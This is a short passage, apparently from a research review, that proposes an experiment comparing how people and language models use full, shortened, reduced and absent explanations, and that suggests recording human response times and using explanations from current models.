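None of the studies described here compares people and language models on the same explanations at several lengths. Such an experiment could give both groups a full explanation, a shorter version with the same content, a version with some content removed, and no explanation. If both groups did worse without the removed content, that content probably mattered. If people became faster or more accurate with the shorter wording and the language models didn't change, the benefit would come from reducing human effort. The experiment would need to record people's response times, and it should use explanations from current models, since the existing human tests used explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
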